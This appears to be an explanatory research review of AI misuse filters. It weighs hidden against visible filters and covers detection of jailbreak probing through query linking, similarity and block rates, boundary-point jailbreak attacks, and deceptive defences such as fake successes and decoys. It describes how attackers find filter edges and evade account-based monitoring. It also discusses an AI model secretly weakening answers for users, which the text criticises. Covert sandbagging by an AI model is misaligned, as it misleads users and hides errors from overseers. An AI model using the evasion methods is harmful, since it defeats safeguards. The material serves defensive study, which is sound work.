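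The best argument for secrecy, from Anthropic's explanation for the original plan, is that it can benefit honest users. An attacker can find the edge of a visible filter by trial and error, then word a dangerous request to fall just outside it. The provider therefore has to leave a wide margin, which also catches harmless requests. A hidden filter doesn't reveal its edge, so it can be narrower and affect fewer people by mistake.

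The biology filter shows this drawback in practice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter because a more precise one that also resisted jailbreaks needed further research, which would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Researchers with legitimate biology questions met refusals until Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to exempt more harmless uses. When Anthropic made the AI-development safeguards visible, it also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives.

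Whether secrecy is worth it depends on how much worse a hidden mistake is than a visible one. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly affects ten honest users, while a visible one affects a hundred. The hidden filter does less harm overall only if each hidden mistake is less than ten times as harmful as a visible one.

Secretly weakening an answer could easily do more harm than openly refusing. A user who sees a refusal can complain or use another model, but one who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it. An AI researcher, for example, might abandon a good method because Claude wrote poor code for testing it. The provider also receives fewer complaints, so it is less likely to discover its own mistakes. Once people know that answers may be secretly weakened, those doing similar work have reason to doubt any disappointing answer, even though the filter affects almost none of them.

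The secrecy might also have failed against its main targets. Hidden weakening is most likely to deceive people who can't check the answer, but a rival AI company can run Claude's code, measure the results and compare them with another model's. The company would also have known what to look for from the safety document.

These objections apply much more to hiding a refusal than to withholding the reason for it. An honest user who receives an unexplained refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. But the user will take longer to find the cause, and for most users that is probably a worse problem than the small advantage an attacker would gain from being told the broad category of refusal.

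### Why a series of probes stands out

A service has to link messages to each other to detect a deletion test. If it judges each message separately, a request with one word missing just looks like a typo. Sixty-four copies of the same request, each missing a different word, suggest a deletion test, but only if the service compares them.

The simplest way to link queries is by account. Someone can get around this by opening many accounts, although stricter registration makes that harder, as it did for Citizen Lab's researchers on WeChat.

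Similarity can link messages from different accounts. One measure divides the number of words that two messages share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a message has 64 different words, two copies that each lack a different word share 62 of the 64, so J is 97%. Two halves of the message share no words, so J is zero. A service looking for a halving test must therefore compare each half with the full message, which gives a J of 50%. To do this, the service must keep some record of what users wrote, which reduces their privacy.

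The third signal is the rate of blocked requests. Suppose an honest account sends 1,000 requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or five on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 15 or more blocks in a day is about 0.02%. An attacker running a halving test gets blocked about half the time, so they would reach 15 blocks after about 30 messages.

Even this threshold would flag about 230 honest accounts a day on a service with a million of them. The true number would be higher because mistaken blocks cluster in particular accounts. A biologist who asks about biology all day can be blocked repeatedly, and an application that keeps resending a refused conversation produces a run of blocked, nearly identical requests, like an attacker's. A high block rate therefore justifies looking more closely at an account, but not banning it automatically.

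Some probing triggers no blocks. Phantom's counting test included no harmful requests, so only the volume or similarity of its messages could have revealed it. An attacker who practises on a copy of an open-weight model sends the service nothing until the attack is ready.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the AISI work, recommends monitoring traffic in batches. The paper's attack on Anthropic's filter took 660,000 queries and set off many flags. It advises providers to combine several sources of data, use both simple rules and analysis of behaviour, and review traffic as it arrives and again afterwards. A provider should expect some individual attacks to get through and design the whole system to withstand them.

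The evidence for this advice is indirect. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they expect ordinary accounts would probably have lost access. They did not test a monitoring system, so their results don't show how quickly one would have reacted or how many honest users it would have flagged. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

Davies and colleagues also report early findings from Anthropic on defences that look at one message at a time. One such defence sends each request at random to either of two similar classifiers, which may make the service more robust even if each classifier is vulnerable by itself. This is probably because the prober can't rely on a single reply. If the two classifiers disagree about a message, the service blocks it half the time, and the prober would need to send it five times for a 97% chance of getting it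 through at least once. The repeats slow the search and are easy to notice.

### Sending false successes

Some researchers propose giving automated attackers wrong information instead of less information. *Concealment of Intent* (2025) argues for this with a game-theoretic model in which an attacker probes for a defender's weakest point and then concentrates on it. The defender can fake a weak point by accepting some harmful requests and returning useless answers, then guard that point heavily. In the model, an attacker who believes the false signal never does better than one with accurate information.

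*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) calculates how much misdirection could help against automated attacks, which use one model to write prompts and another, the judge, to decide which replies count as successes. If the filter simply refuses whatever it catches, repeated tries will almost certainly succeed eventually. For example, if each try has a 4.5% chance of getting a harmful answer past the filter and having the judge recognise it, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 99% chance of at least one success.

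Now suppose the filter answers with convincing nonsense, and let f be the chance that a try produces nonsense that fools the judge. The attacker has a growing pile of apparent successes and can check only K of them by hand. However many tries the attacker makes, the chance that at least one checked answer is real is no more than

P = 1 − (f / (p + f))ᴷ

If f is 66.5%, an attacker succeeds at most 6.3% of the time by checking one answer, 48% by checking ten and 96% by checking fifty. The defence therefore works only while answers are hard to check. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that it may not suit cases where the attacker can confirm success directly, for example by obtaining a key.

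They tested a simple version that opens with a cooperative sentence, expands the shuffled words of the request into a harmless passage and ends with a follow-up question. They ran three attack programs, each with 50 harmful goals, against two old models behind the Llama Guard 3 filter. One of the models had been trained to stop refusing. The table shows the share of goals for which each attack produced a harmful answer, first with refusals and then with misleading replies.

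| Attack program | Vicuna | Model without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 20% / 0% | 20% / 2% |
| PAIR | 10% / 0% | 10% / 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6% / 0% | 16% / 0% |

Some of these differences amount to only a few successes, but the total fell from 41 in 300 attempts to one. GPTFuzz also stopped searching much sooner, after fewer than seven rounds on average instead of 34 or more, because its judge wrongly classified an attack as successful. The result therefore depends partly on the programs' stopping rules. An attacker who read the answer, saw that it was useless and restarted the search would get more chances.

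Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested a similar defence called ProAct on six models. When the target refuses a request, ProAct writes a fake answer that looks harmful, sometimes in a code such as Morse, and revises it until a separate judge model accepts it. In the best case, it cut an attack's success rate from 94% to zero. But an attack that spreads its request over several turns still succeeded 80% of the time on one model, down from 95%. ProAct responds only to refusals, so it does nothing in a conversation without one. When an output filter could also trigger the fake answers, this multi-turn attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 8% to 26% for the filter alone.

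None of this research shows what happens to honest users whom the service flags by mistake. ProAct did not change two models' scores on an instruction-following test, but the tasks in that test are harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse them. The users at risk are those whose innocent questions sound alarming. One of Kwon's small models refused most such questions, and ProAct would have turned each refusal into a fake answer. Soosahabi and Namsani say that they did not study the effect on ordinary users, and that a clear refusal may still be the right response in a chatbot.

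Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim in *HoneyTrap* that their defence, which gives attackers vague and evasive replies over several turns, leaves harmless queries unaffected. It reduced attack success by an average of 68.77% compared with other defences on four models that are now out of date. However, their data contained only 100 harmless conversations. Even if the defence handled all of them correctly, it could still mislead about 3% of honest users, which could mean millions of people on a large service.

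Defenders have also deceived AI agents that break into computer systems, using decoys instead of false answers. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake weaknesses in web applications and sent any visitor who tried to exploit them to an isolated copy. Real break-ins by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 26 in 40 tasks to five. Those by another attack program fell from 20 in 40 to none, although only 31 of its runs with the defence were valid. In about half of that program's runs against the decoys, its attack worked on the copy. Such decoys do little harm to honest users, who have no reason to touch them, whereas anyone's question can contain an alarming word.

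Attackers can learn to expect decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attack agent identified decoy systems 19% of the time with its normal prompt and 97% of the time when the prompt listed signs to look for. The decoys were publicly available and probably easier to recognise than custom-made ones. Still, an attacker could give a judge model similar instructions about fake answers. According to Soosahabi and Namsani, a stricter judge would also discard more of the attacker's real successes.

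A service could spare most honest users who ask one awkward question by sending misleading replies only after its monitoring had linked a series of suspicious requests. Soosahabi and Namsani describe their strategy this way, but in their experiments the filter replaced every answer it judged harmful, starting with the first. Waiting would give attackers some genuine refusals to learn from, and the experiments don't show how much of the deception's benefit would remain.
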